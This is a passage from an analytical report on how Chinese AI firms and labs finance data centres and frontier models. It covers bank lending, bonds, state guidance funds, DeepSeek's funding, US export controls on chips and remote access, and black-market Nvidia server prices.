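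American lenders also worry about the resale value of AI chips. CoreWeave, a company that rents out these chips, borrowed billions of dollars against them at a high single-digit interest rate, according to the financial news service 9fin. CoreWeave must repay all the principal in instalments, so the lenders don't depend on what the chips are worth when the loan ends. Nvidia has also announced a $500 billion arrangement for leasing its chips, funded by investment firms including Apollo and KKR, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI chip financing*. China has no leasing programme of comparable size, and its companies can't simply join the American one, because export controls restrict which chips they may own.

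The controls can complicate loans even outside China. 9fin reported that bankers have been working on a loan of $3 billion to $4 billion for a data centre in Indonesia, with the centre's chips as collateral. Some of the data centre's users are Chinese companies that can't legally buy some of those chips, which makes it harder to write a contract covering what happens to the collateral.

### Selling finished data centres to the public

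Data centre buildings are easier to finance. In August 2025 the operators RangeIDC and GDS listed China's first two public data centre investment trusts, in Shenzhen and Shanghai. Such a trust buys a finished data centre with investors' money and pays them from the rent. The operator can then use the proceeds of the sale to build another.

The operator's half of the hypothetical data centre cost 4 billion yuan. Suppose it earns 300 million a year in rent after costs. Investors who want a 6% yield would pay 5 billion for it, so the operator would recover its 4 billion and have another billion to put towards the next building. Investors who want 7.5% would pay only 4 billion, and at any higher yield the operator would sell at a loss.

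Selling shares in the trust is, strictly speaking, also equity financing, because investors own part of the trust and the operator has no duty to repay them. But investors are buying the rent from one building, which is much easier to value than the future of an AI lab. They also take over the operator's risk that the tenant leaves.

Chinese data centre operators have so far raised more than $1 billion by selling asset-backed securities, which resemble these trusts, according to AllMind AI's *China's Data Centers Are Plugging Into REIT-Style Financing Wave*. That is less than 1% of this year's AI capex. Trusts also need a finished building with a tenant, so an operator must first pay for construction another way.

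### The American bond boom

American companies have borrowed much more. Five of them raised a net $163 billion of debt in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025, by Rhodium Group's count. By late October, cloud companies and data centre developers worldwide had sold almost $368 billion of bonds this year, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to 金融界. Most of these companies are probably American, and the total is nearly half of Rhodium's estimate for American data centre investment in 2026.

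Technology companies also use debt that doesn't appear on their balance sheets. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes the usual arrangement. A technology company and its partners set up a separate company, which borrows to build a data centre. The technology company owns only a minority stake in the new company, but it signs a long lease on the data centre and sometimes guarantees part of the debt. BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the technology company must keep making payments much like those on a loan. ByteDance's leases with Chinese data centre operators have a similar effect, since the operators borrow against rent that ByteDance has promised to pay.

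Demand for American technology bonds weakened over the summer. In February, investors ordered nearly $5 of bonds for every dollar that the large technology companies sold, but by July orders had fallen below $2, according to figures from Apollo's chief economist quoted by Huxiu. Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds in July and had to pay an extra 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points on the longest-dated part.

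That is more a warning about the future than a serious cost today. Even on the whole $25 billion, an extra 0.2 points would cost only $50 million a year, and investors still ordered more bonds than were sold. But demand can fall very quickly. An American company that has committed to several years of construction may then have to pay much higher interest, sell shares or build less. China's platform companies depend less on bond investors, and their banks are more likely to keep lending in a slump, partly because the state owns most of the large banks.

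### Borrowing half of the 2027 budget

Half of Rhodium's capex forecast for 2027 is about 650 billion yuan. The table shows the first-year cost of borrowing that much, in billions of yuan. It uses Tencent's rates for the loan and the bonds, and assumes 5% for a four-year lease.

| Form of borrowing | Interest rate | Interest in the first year | Total due in the first year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
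| Yuan bank loan, repaid in equal parts over five years | 2.8% | 18 | 148 |
| Ten-year dim sum bond | 2.4% | 16 | 16 |
| Ten-year dollar bond | 6.1% | 40 | 40 |
| Finance lease, four years | 5% | 33 | 183 |

Bonds appear to have the best repayment terms, because the borrower repays no principal for ten years. But selling 650 billion yuan of them would push up the interest rate, since that is about 60% of all the dim sum bonds sold between January and mid-October. The chips would also wear out long before the bonds fell due, so the companies would have to set money aside or keep paying for equipment they had scrapped. Banks could supply the whole 650 billion yuan by increasing their new lending by about 4%.

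Tencent could afford to borrow half of its 2027 capex. If capex stays near the third-quarter level, that half would be about 163 billion yuan, and interest at 2.8% would take little more than 1% of the yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation that S&P expects. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and the state telecoms operators could probably do the same. Data centre operators can borrow against buildings with reliable tenants. Companies that rent out chips can also borrow, but at higher interest rates, and they are more likely to fail if rents drop.

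Borrowing would leave out the labs, and the other companies couldn't rely on it forever. If those companies borrowed 650 billion yuan every year on five-year terms, by 2032 they would owe nearly 2 trillion yuan and their repayments would equal their new borrowing. They would then have to pay for any new data centres from what the earlier ones earned, or from their shopping, games and advertising businesses.

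## Whether the state will pay for frontier models

Banks lend the labs very little, and selling shares has become expensive for most labs, so the Chinese state is the only remaining source of very large sums. It already spends heavily on AI, but mostly on chips, servers and data centres, which labs can use only by renting them.

### Five routes for state money

| Route | Who decides | What the money mainly buys | Whether a lab can use it |
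| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance funds | Ministries set the aims, and local officials and hired fund managers choose the companies | Shares in companies in favoured industries | Yes, if a fund buys its shares |
| State-owned banks | Regulators set priorities, and the banks approve each loan | Land, buildings and equipment | Hardly, because it has little to pledge |
| State telecoms operators | Their managers, under state ownership | Data centres, servers and networks | As a paying customer |
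| Local subsidies | City and provincial governments | Part of a data centre's land or electricity | Indirectly, if the data centre lowers its rent |
| National computing network | The state planning agency | Linked data centres, mostly with Chinese technology | As a paying customer |

Subsidies often come with conditions. The state pays half the electricity bills of some of China's biggest data centres, provided they use only Chinese chips, according to the Bloomberg article *Why China's Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*. The hypothetical data centre spends 200 to 250 million yuan a year on electricity, so this subsidy would save its owner 100 to 125 million. Over six years that comes to 600 to 750 million yuan, or 10 to 12.5% of what the chips and servers cost. If using Chinese chips added much more than that to the cost of the same work, an owner who could get foreign chips would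 do better without the subsidy.

### How a guidance fund chooses companies

ChinaTalk reported that government guidance funds had 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) of committed capital at the end of 2024. Their backers have promised this money but have not paid all of it.

The state's share of Chinese venture capital grew as other investors left. Deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of total deal value in 2018 to about 20% in 2023. By 2025, state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital that the data company Zerone tracked in China's private equity market, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to Chen (2026) in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*.

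In 2025, for example, the planning agency and the finance ministry set up the national venture capital guidance fund with 100 billion yuan. It invests in three regional funds, which invest in smaller funds, usually run by private venture capital firms. These smaller funds buy shares in companies. The government hopes to attract a trillion yuan from regional governments and private investors, ten times what it put in.

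The national funds can in theory wait 15 to 20 years for a return, but the people who choose the companies usually can't. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they move on. They often require a company to invest in the local economy in exchange for funding.

Private fund managers want their money back quickly too. ChinaTalk found that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain a redemption clause. This clause requires the company to buy back an investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as listing on the stock exchange by a set date. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable.

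Equity is almost as risky for a lab as a loan if the lab must buy back its shares when it fails to list. For example, a fund might buy 1 billion yuan of shares on the condition that the lab either lists within five years or buys them back at 8% annual compound interest. If the lab didn't list, it would owe the fund 1.47 billion yuan, probably when other investors no longer wanted to invest either.

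Investors in DeepSeek's first funding round agreed not to sell their stakes for five years, according to Yang (2026) in *消息称DeepSeek已完成其首轮外部融资，筹集超500亿元*. A less famous lab probably couldn't get such terms.

### The $295 billion computing network

In June 2026, government agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centres, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026). State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them. The plan would use government debt, and at least 80% of the technology would be Chinese, according to The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026). It would also link the country's computing centres into a single grid by 2028, the same article reports.

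Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traces the figure to January 2025, when three government bodies issued guidelines for the country's data infrastructure and officials said the work would "drive" around 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. Such a total normally includes companies' own spending, so the state's contribution could be much smaller. Bloomberg's sources may have been describing a newer version of the plan, but the sum and period match, which suggests that Trivium China is right about the figure's origin.

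Spread evenly, 2 trillion yuan is 400 billion a year, or 43% of the 932 billion that Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to spend in 2026. Adding the two figures would double-count some spending, because Rhodium's forecast already includes the telecoms operators. The planning agency's more recent estimate is 4 trillion yuan for 2026 to 2030, but it probably includes company spending as well.

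The network would give users shared access to computing power for training and running models, according to *China Plans $295 Billion AI Investment Focused on Interconnected Network*. That could help small labs that struggle to get capacity from the cloud companies, though they would presumably still have to pay for it. A large training run usually needs thousands of chips in one place, so linking scattered data centres would probably help more with running models than with training them.

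### What the state has bought shares in

According to Huxiu's summary of the Rhodium report, guidance funds and government investment platforms have supplied 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers since 2023, and banks, mostly state-owned, have supplied another 14%. In AI cloud computing, direct government investment made up about 30%. Private investors supplied most of the money for models and applications.

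The sizes of the national funds fit this pattern. The state's main chip fund, the Big Fund, raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase, 204 billion in its second and 344 billion in its third, which began in 2024. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, set up in January 2025, has 60 billion yuan and must also cover computing, data, robots and self-driving cars. The whole fund is about a fifth of the 284 billion yuan that Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot have raised this year.

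Rhodium may have undercounted the state's share of investment in models. If a private venture capital firm gets 80% of its money from state investors and buys 1 billion yuan of a lab's shares, 800 million yuan of that is state money. Rhodium might have counted the whole billion as private. But the same problem would affect its figures for chips, so the contrast between chips and models would probably remain.

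Huxiu attributes the contrast partly to the labs' lack of collateral. This helps explain why banks prefer to lend against hardware, but it doesn't explain the 47%, because that money was used to buy shares, which doesn't require collateral.

Huxiu also points out that chips and servers show up in official statistics. That may matter more, since a local official with three years in a post can point to a new server factory more easily than to a better language model.

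Self-sufficiency is the most convincing reason for the state to pay for frontier models. The United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and extended its export rules in 2020. Beijing learned from these measures that commercial success can't protect a company whose foreign suppliers may have to stop selling to it, according to Zongyuan Zoe Liu's *China's Economic Grand Strategy*. The state gives its heaviest support to semiconductors and leaves AI software frameworks to the big technology companies, according to MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged investors to put money into "hard technology", Chen reported.

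China has to make the chips it can't buy, but its labs have built strong models mostly with private money. The state may therefore have stayed out because its money wasn't needed. Rhodium Group forecasts that the state will keep favouring chips, a forecast that would be most likely to prove wrong if private investors stopped funding the labs.

### State money in DeepSeek

In spring 2026, press reports linked several state investors to DeepSeek's first funding round. AllMind AI summarized one report that the Big Fund was leading the round. In Caixin's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*, an investment executive named state-backed funds, the national social security fund and Hangzhou's state capital as possible investors. The table separates this reported interest from what happened later.

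| State investor | Reported interest or commitment | Completed investment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Big Fund | Would lead the first round | Not among the main investors later reported |
| Social security fund and Hangzhou state capital | Might join the first round | Not among the main investors later reported |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | Promised 1 billion yuan in the first round | On DeepSeek's register in July, with 0.28% |
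| China Mobile and China Telecom | Joined the second round | Named in November's registration records as investors in the second-round vehicle |

The 0.28% stake appears in a July change to the company register, reported by 东方财富网. If the fund paid 1 billion yuan for it, DeepSeek was worth about 357 billion yuan, or $53 billion. Yang put the valuation at more than $50 billion, so the fund probably paid about what it had promised.

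That was only 2% of the money DeepSeek raised in the round, but the state fund got better terms than anyone else. It was the only outside investor to buy shares directly and to get voting rights. The others, including Tencent and CATL, invested through partnerships that Liang Wenfeng manages. The fund's voting rights matter little in practice because Liang still controls the company.

The state was much more prominent in the second round. China Mobile and China Telecom took part, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* describes other participants as some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. If state-backed investors supplied 27% of the money, as reported, they put in about 28 billion yuan ($4.3 billion).

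The state's share of DeepSeek's funding rose from about 2% to 27% between the two rounds, assuming the AI fund was the only state investor in the first. This is the best evidence that the state will pay for frontier models, but it is too recent to be included in Rhodium's figures, which came out in September.

Still, private investors supplied nearly three-quarters of the second round, and 28 billion yuan is only 8% of the Big Fund's third phase. DeepSeek was also turning investors away, so it would have raised the money without the state. Its success is weak evidence on whether the state would rescue a lab that private investors had abandoned.

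### Zhipu, and the allegations in Congress

The state has invested in Zhipu too, Chen found, but the company's share price still fell this year. State-owned companies and government agencies also support Zhipu by buying its profitable installed systems.

The foreword to a joint report by two US House of Representatives committees, published on 20 November, alleges more broadly that leading Chinese developers are "sustaining heavy losses" with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The report, available from the House Homeland Security Committee, has an annex on state support for Chinese AI developers (Annex B) that is only two or three pages long.

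The report has a political purpose. The chairmen who released it are both Republicans, and the House Select Committee on China titled its announcement *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). According to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the report cautions American companies against using Chinese open-weight models. Its recommendations begin with building an American alternative. The chairmen therefore have a reason to make Chinese prices look like the result of state support.

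DeepSeek's shareholder register includes state funds and state-owned shareholders. But the foreword gives no amounts, and the labs don't seem to need state money to cover their losses. The AI fund put 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek, more than the company's net loss of 715 million from January to July. But DeepSeek raised about 50 billion from Liang and other investors in the same round, so it could have covered that loss many times over without the fund.

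### What worked for electric cars

The case for state funding rests mainly on earlier industries that the government succeeded in building even though many of the companies it backed failed. About 500 electric vehicle ventures started in China between 2015 and 2019, with the help of subsidies, tax breaks and easy production licences, according to ChinaTalk. Roughly 400 closed after 2020, when the subsidies began to shrink and competition grew. The survivors had learned to build cars very cheaply, and in 2025 BYD sold about 38% more battery-electric cars than Tesla. State capital built the solar panel industry in a similar way.

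Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* offers some support for this approach in AI. It reports that the government invested first in 71% of the 4,115 AI companies that had both government and private investors. The companies that government funds chose had usually produced less software than privately funded companies before the investment, but their output grew faster afterward.

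The researchers think private investors treat government investment as a signal and follow it. That is plausible, but private investors might have backed some of the same companies anyway, and fast growth is easier from a low starting point. Stanford SCCEI concludes that it is unclear whether the gains in innovation justify the cost.

Language models also differ from cars, which weakens the precedent. BYD gets paid for every car it exports, but anyone can download an open-weight model for free. ChinaTalk reported that competition among Chinese developers cut the price of using models by more than 90%. This spread AI widely, which suits the government, but it left the labs with less revenue and a greater need for outside money. And when a carmaker fails, another company can use its factory for years, while a failed lab's model soon becomes outdated.

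ChinaTalk nevertheless argues that Chinese AI companies mainly need customers abroad, and that the supply of funding isn't what limits them. Logan Wright expects money to be the tighter limit, but ChinaTalk's argument is mostly about young companies, which need much less of it. Chinese companies developing robots and similar machines raised about 50 billion yuan in 610 funding rounds in the first nine months of 2025, an average of 82 million per round. DeepSeek raised twice the 50 billion total in a single round. The state may well have enough money for hundreds of start-ups and still be reluctant to pay for a few frontier labs.

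### Data centres without customers

The case against state funding is that it pays for things nobody needs. ChinaTalk reports that many of the data centres built since the 2023 boom have stood idle or run at 20 to 30% of capacity, and that developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. The government had wanted new computing centres in western provinces, where electricity is cheap, but companies and local governments proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them elsewhere.

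At 25% of capacity, the hypothetical data centre would collect 625 million yuan a year instead of 2.5 billion. Even if its operating costs halved, only 375 million would be left. The owner would then need 27 years to recover the 10 billion yuan, much longer than the chips would last.

China's planning agency has told local governments to act "according to local conditions" and avoid duplicating each other's investments. It has also tightened approvals for new data centres. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, has launched a campaign against excessive competition. Baidu's Robin Li called the rush to build more than 100 similar language models "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power".

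Many observers doubt that the government will enforce these instructions strictly, because it also benefits from overcapacity. Cheap computing and falling prices encourage more companies to use AI, even though investors lose money.

The figures for idle capacity may also be out of date. Huxiu reported that China's market for rented computing power grew by 62% in a year, to 68 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026. By November, DeepSeek was limiting its free users to save computing power. Data centres can sit idle during such a shortage if they have old chips, poor connections or the wrong location. A local government that builds another data centre like this may meet its investment target without giving a lab any computing power it can use.

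### What governments can afford

Guidance funds get most of their money from taxes, land sales, state-owned companies and banks, according to Stanford SCCEI. China's property slump has hurt land sales, which leaves local governments with less to invest. Local and provincial governments created an average of 238 venture funds a year from 2013 to 2018, but 115 a year after that, because the economy slowed and the rules became stricter. Boullenois and colleagues predicted in 2024 that tighter budgets would force the government to choose more carefully what to support.

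Local governments also provide many of the grants and tax breaks, and China is unwilling to share the details, according to Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal* (2025). Outsiders therefore can't work out how much the support costs or how quickly a city could run out of money for it.

Some local governments can still borrow through companies they own, known as local government financing vehicles. Rhodium Group found that these companies can press banks for low interest rates. They must still repay the principal, however, and a data centre running at a quarter of its capacity would contribute little to those repayments.

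The central government can afford more. The 284 billion yuan that the four labs have raised this year is less than the 344 billion in the Big Fund's third phase, although that fund will be spent over many years. Beijing could therefore replace a year of the labs' fundraising. Doing so repeatedly would be much harder, because if the labs' needs doubled every year, three years of full state funding would cost about 2 trillion yuan, as much as the five-year plan for the national computing network.

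## How much frontier computing power the money buys

The supply of chips limits how much computing power Chinese companies can buy, whether their money comes from investors, banks or the state. American export rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and smuggled ones cost several times the American price. These higher prices affect a company's budget far more than interest rates do. In the earlier loan example, cutting the rate from 5% to 2.8% lowered the first payment by 9%, while paying five times as much for servers would make the loan five times as large.

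### How a chip shortage turns into a money shortage

At first, a chip shortage leaves companies with cash they would rather spend. Tencent's capital spending fell in 2025 because it couldn't get enough chips. Rhodium Group found that Alibaba had less trouble because it could produce its own chips and had better access to data centres abroad.

If the shortage lasts, buyers bid up prices. A 30% rise, about as much as Tencent said in August that it could gain by reselling some of its computing orders, would add 1.8 billion yuan to the 6 billion yuan cost of the hypothetical data centre's chips and servers. The owner would have to raise that extra money without getting any more computing power, and at the old rent would recover the investment in 5.9 years instead of five.

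The owner will probably raise the rent too. A 10% increase would shorten the payback time to 5.2 years, but the tenants would pay for it, and many of them are labs that depend on shareholders' money. A chip shortage can therefore increase the labs' need for equity even though they buy few chips themselves.

Capex totals don't show how much of an increase comes from higher prices. Rhodium expects Chinese AI capex to grow by 103% in 2026, measured in yuan. If computing power became 20% more expensive, that growth in spending would buy only 69% more of it. Computing power normally gets cheaper, because each generation of chips does more work for the money. But in June, five-year-old Nvidia A100 servers tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000, after a crackdown on smuggling, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026).

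### Where Chinese companies get their chips

Rhodium Group reported that shipments of Nvidia's H200 to China would begin in August 2026. The H200 is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B300 and GB300. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a US government rule issued in January, made these sales possible. The rule's conditions, published in the Federal Register, limit total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to 50% of the number shipped to American users. The H200 ceiling will probably rise slowly from now on, because American buyers prefer newer chips.

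Blackwell chips remain off limits to China. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump has said the United States might allow their sale there in two or three years, once something newer is available.

The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has been supplying more chips this year, and Huawei is Tencent's largest domestic supplier. For 2027, Tencent may also buy more from Enflame, a chip designer it backs, and Alibaba plans to spend more on its own T-Head chips, AsiaOne reported. ByteDance plans to spend more on chips it designs itself and to keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

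Having more chip designers doesn't increase manufacturing capacity, though. Some Chinese designers had relied on TSMC in Taiwan, the world's leading contract chipmaker. In November, TSMC suspended some of their advanced orders and steered the designers towards much older production processes, because new American rules had ended its ability to make such chips without individual licences. These designers will presumably turn to SMIC, which already faces limits on expansion. Shifting spending from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers may therefore raise the price of Chinese chips before it increases their number.

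Chinese companies had been training their best models on rented chips in overseas data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia, where Blackwell chips were legal. Renting was cheap by Chinese standards and required no smuggling. In November, the US government moved to restrict the practice.

### What the November rule requires

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said its interim final rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing export limits by renting computing power in third countries. The Bureau filed the rule on 16 November. It took effect on 19 November, though the Bureau is still collecting comments and can change it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

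The rule controls the chips rather than the rental contract, so it doesn't ban renting outright. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips. A company can't avoid the limit by spreading its work over several linked data centres, because they are counted together. Small customers can keep renting, but 760 H100s are too few to train one of the largest models.

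Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements contestable, so the Bureau's treatment of existing data centres may lead to disputes.

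The rule's effect depends on enforcement. The Bureau has to enforce it, but says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The Commerce Department has since put seven companies in Southeast Asia on a trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying Chinese customers. But Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of Rhodium Group think the most likely outcome is a muddle between strict enforcement and a deal with Beijing. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are waiting to see what Washington does before deciding how much of their Nvidia budgets to move.

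Some data centre owners are already responding. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reported that sellers have offered thousands of B300 chips since the rule came out. Two people familiar with the sales said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Asian data centres are also offering spare capacity to American customers.

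The cost of renting B300s in China has risen by nearly 10% since mid-November, 方 reported. In the United States, it fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. These changes are what one would expect if the rule were pushing chips away from Chinese users, though it may not explain the whole American fall, because supply there was already improving.

### What Tencent and Alibaba told investors

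Tencent said the rule would delay its next Hunyuan model but not affect its cloud business. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expected the rule to affect next year's products and said it was too early to tell what would happen to the Qwen models, according to Ganglani. Alibaba also warned that the rule might affect some of its plans for data centres around the world, Chan reported.

Alibaba nevertheless kept its targets for 2030, which include $100 billion of cloud revenue from outside customers. Wu said T-Head's current chips could already support training very large models, and that Alibaba's work on domestic computing power was ahead of schedule. But he does not expect production to increase substantially until 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng similarly said in the summer that the software and tools for Chinese chips were fine but production capacity was the bottleneck, according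 to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026).

Wu has chips to sell and Liang wants to buy them, so their agreement is some evidence. But both have reasons to praise Chinese chips in front of investors, and neither has shown that a frontier model trained entirely on those chips can match the best American models.

### What $1 billion buys

Black-market prices suggest what the most desperate buyers will pay. In early December, a B300 server, which contains eight Blackwell chips, cost about $3 million in China, 方 reported. The American price was about $550,000, according to *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志. 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026) gave a lower American price of about $400,000 in June. The Chinese price is therefore about 5.5 or 7.5 times as high, depending on which American figure is right. The lower ratio is better supported, because *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell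 B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) also put it at five to six.

| Price | Cost of one server | Servers for $1 billion | Chips for $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, lower figure | $0.4 million | 2,500 | 20,000 |
| United States, factory price | $0.55 million | 1,800 | 14,500 |
| China, June | $1.2 million | 840 | 6,700 |
| Shenzhen, 10 October | $2.5 million | 390 | 3,200 |
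| China, early December | $3 million | 330 | 2,700 |

With $1 billion, a buyer in China gets only 330 servers, while an American buyer gets at least 1,800. Most of the price increase in China came before the November rule. Sellers in Shenzhen asked 5.5 to 7 million yuan per server in April and more than 17 million in October. The price at least doubled while Chinese labs were raising record sums and smuggling was getting harder.

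Large companies don't buy their servers on the black market. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. That would buy about 8,100 servers at the American factory price, but only about 1,500 at the black-market price. The black market couldn't supply that many anyway. Resellers in Shenzhen say that the B300 is out of stock and that customers have to settle for older chips.

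财经杂志 followed a middleman who spent two months looking for B300s without completing a sale. One night he found 40 or 50 people, all middlemen, outside a hotel where a seller was said to be staying. When he did find a server, the owner would sell it only to someone who also ordered eight more for later delivery. A supposed buyer sent him a forged bank statement.

A listed company also has more to lose than a small trader. Nvidia refuses to service smuggled servers, and a company caught buying them could face legal trouble in both countries and lose its legal supplies.

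Until November, big companies could rent servers abroad for much less than it cost to buy them on the Chinese black market. At $7.19 per chip per hour, renting an eight-chip server in the United States for a year costs about $504,000, so the $3 million black-market price of one server would pay for about six years of rent. Prices in Southeast Asia may differ, but a company that could rent at similar prices had little reason to deal with smugglers. The black-market price is therefore a poor guide to what Tencent or ByteDance paid for computing power in 2026. It more closely reflects what computing power is worth to those who can't rent abroad, and the new rule could stop far more companies from doing so.

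### Four Huawei chips for one from Nvidia

Huawei's chips are legal and come with support, but each does less work. Liang told investors that four Huawei 950s match one Nvidia GB300, according to a record of the meeting that leaked in July. Training a model as large as the world's biggest would take about 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Huawei chips, according to *DeepSeek: 1 NVIDIA GB300 GPU = 4 Huawei Ascend 950 GPUs* (2026), a summary on the Serbian news site Naslovi.net.

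The ratio limits how much Huawei's chips are worth to a buyer. One-eighth of an American B300 server costs about $69,000. If the GB300, which uses the same generation of chip, costs about the same, a Huawei chip and its share of the server must cost less than about $17,000 to match Nvidia's price for the same computing power. If the alternative is an Nvidia chip at the Chinese black-market price, the Huawei chip can cost up to $94,000. Export controls therefore let Huawei sell weaker chips at a high price, although a buyer as large as Tencent can presumably negotiate.

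Four Huawei chips will probably also use more electricity than one GB300. Nvidia rates the GB300 at up to 1,400 watts, so the Huawei option uses more power if each of its chips draws more than 350 watts. If each draws 600 watts, the 200,000 Huawei chips need 120 megawatts and the 50,000 GB300s need 70, before cooling and other equipment.

Drawing the extra 50 megawatts for a year would use 438 million kilowatt-hours. At half a yuan each, that costs 219 million yuan, or about $33 million. This is small for a cluster that costs billions, and China has plenty of cheap power. Connecting four times as many chips so that they work as one machine is harder than powering them.

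### Training a model and serving its users

During training, thousands of chips work on the same model and have to keep exchanging results. Every chip may have to wait for the slowest connection, and a single failure can interrupt the whole job. Using more, weaker chips makes both problems worse. Serving users is much easier to divide up, because a few chips can answer one request while others answer the next, and the two groups never need to communicate. This is why Tencent can run its cloud business on Chinese chips and still expect delays in training.

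No Chinese company appears to publish how much of its capex goes to training and how much to serving. The split may not be fixed, since the same server can do both. ByteDance's split can still be roughly estimated from a figure for how much people use its Doubao models.

As a rule of thumb, serving takes about two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter that the model uses, and training takes about six. Doubao's models handled 180 trillion tokens a day in June. If they use 18 billion parameters per token, as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash does, one day of serving takes:

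2 × 18 billion × 180 trillion = 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations

Suppose ByteDance trained one model for 90 days on the 50,000 GB300s Liang mentioned. If each chip performed 2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed, the run would take 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations, the same number as serving Doubao for 120 days. One such run a year would use about a quarter of the computing power needed to train the model and serve Doubao.

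The true share could easily be higher. Labs run many experiments before a big training run, and Doubao can reuse earlier computation when it processes the same text again, so serving takes less computing power than the formula suggests. Still, most of ByteDance's machines plausibly serve users, and Chinese chips are good enough for that work.

The balance is different at the labs. MiniMax spent about three times as much on research and development, which covers salaries as well as training, as on delivering its services. The labs do the most training relative to their size, so the November rule hurts them most, and they also have the least cash.

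The two uses also differ in how they recover their costs. Liang said DeepSeek sets its API prices to recover its costs in ten months, presumably the cost of the servers that answer requests. Servers that pay for themselves that quickly are easy to finance. A training run earns nothing until the model is finished, and it may never recover its cost if the model disappoints.

### Whether DeepSeek can afford the largest models

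In July, Liang said that DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. Most of it had arrived in the previous month or two. A GB300 is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the cluster he described would have about six times as much computing power as DeepSeek had.

Judging by prices, DeepSeek seems to have enough money to train one of the largest current models, although Liang has said it "can't afford" to. The table compares the $23 billion DeepSeek has raised with the cost of different ways to get the computing power for one such model.

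| Source of computing power | Cost | Share of $23 billion | What stands in the way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6,250 B300 servers at the American factory price | $3.4 billion | 15% | The US bars their export to China |
| The same servers at the Chinese black-market price | $18.8 billion | 82% | Sellers don't have nearly enough |
| 50,000 chips rented for three months at the American rate | $0.8 billion | 3% | The data centre needs a US licence for its chips |
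| 200,000 Huawei 950s, with buildings | at least $4.6 billion | 20% | Huawei may not be able to make enough |

The Huawei figure is the least reliable. It assumes 120 megawatts at $38 million per megawatt, the estimated cost of VNET's Inner Mongolia campus, which probably uses an older Huawei chip. The first two rows leave out buildings and networks. DeepSeek would also need computing power for experiments before the main run, so the rented option might cost several times $0.8 billion.

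Even so, DeepSeek has enough money for any of the four, although black-market servers would use up most of it. The roughly $7.6 billion it had raised when Liang's remarks leaked was already more than twice the cost of the servers at American prices, but DeepSeek couldn't buy them at those prices. According to TechNews's *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達* (2026), Liang said that larger models needed far more resources than DeepSeek could currently obtain, which fits a shortage of chips better than a shortage of money.

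Liang was asking investors for money, so he had a reason to stress how much DeepSeek needed. The company's modest scale may also be partly a choice. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) described Liang as pursuing a distant goal in AI rather than short-term gains, and Liang told investors that restraint made success more likely.

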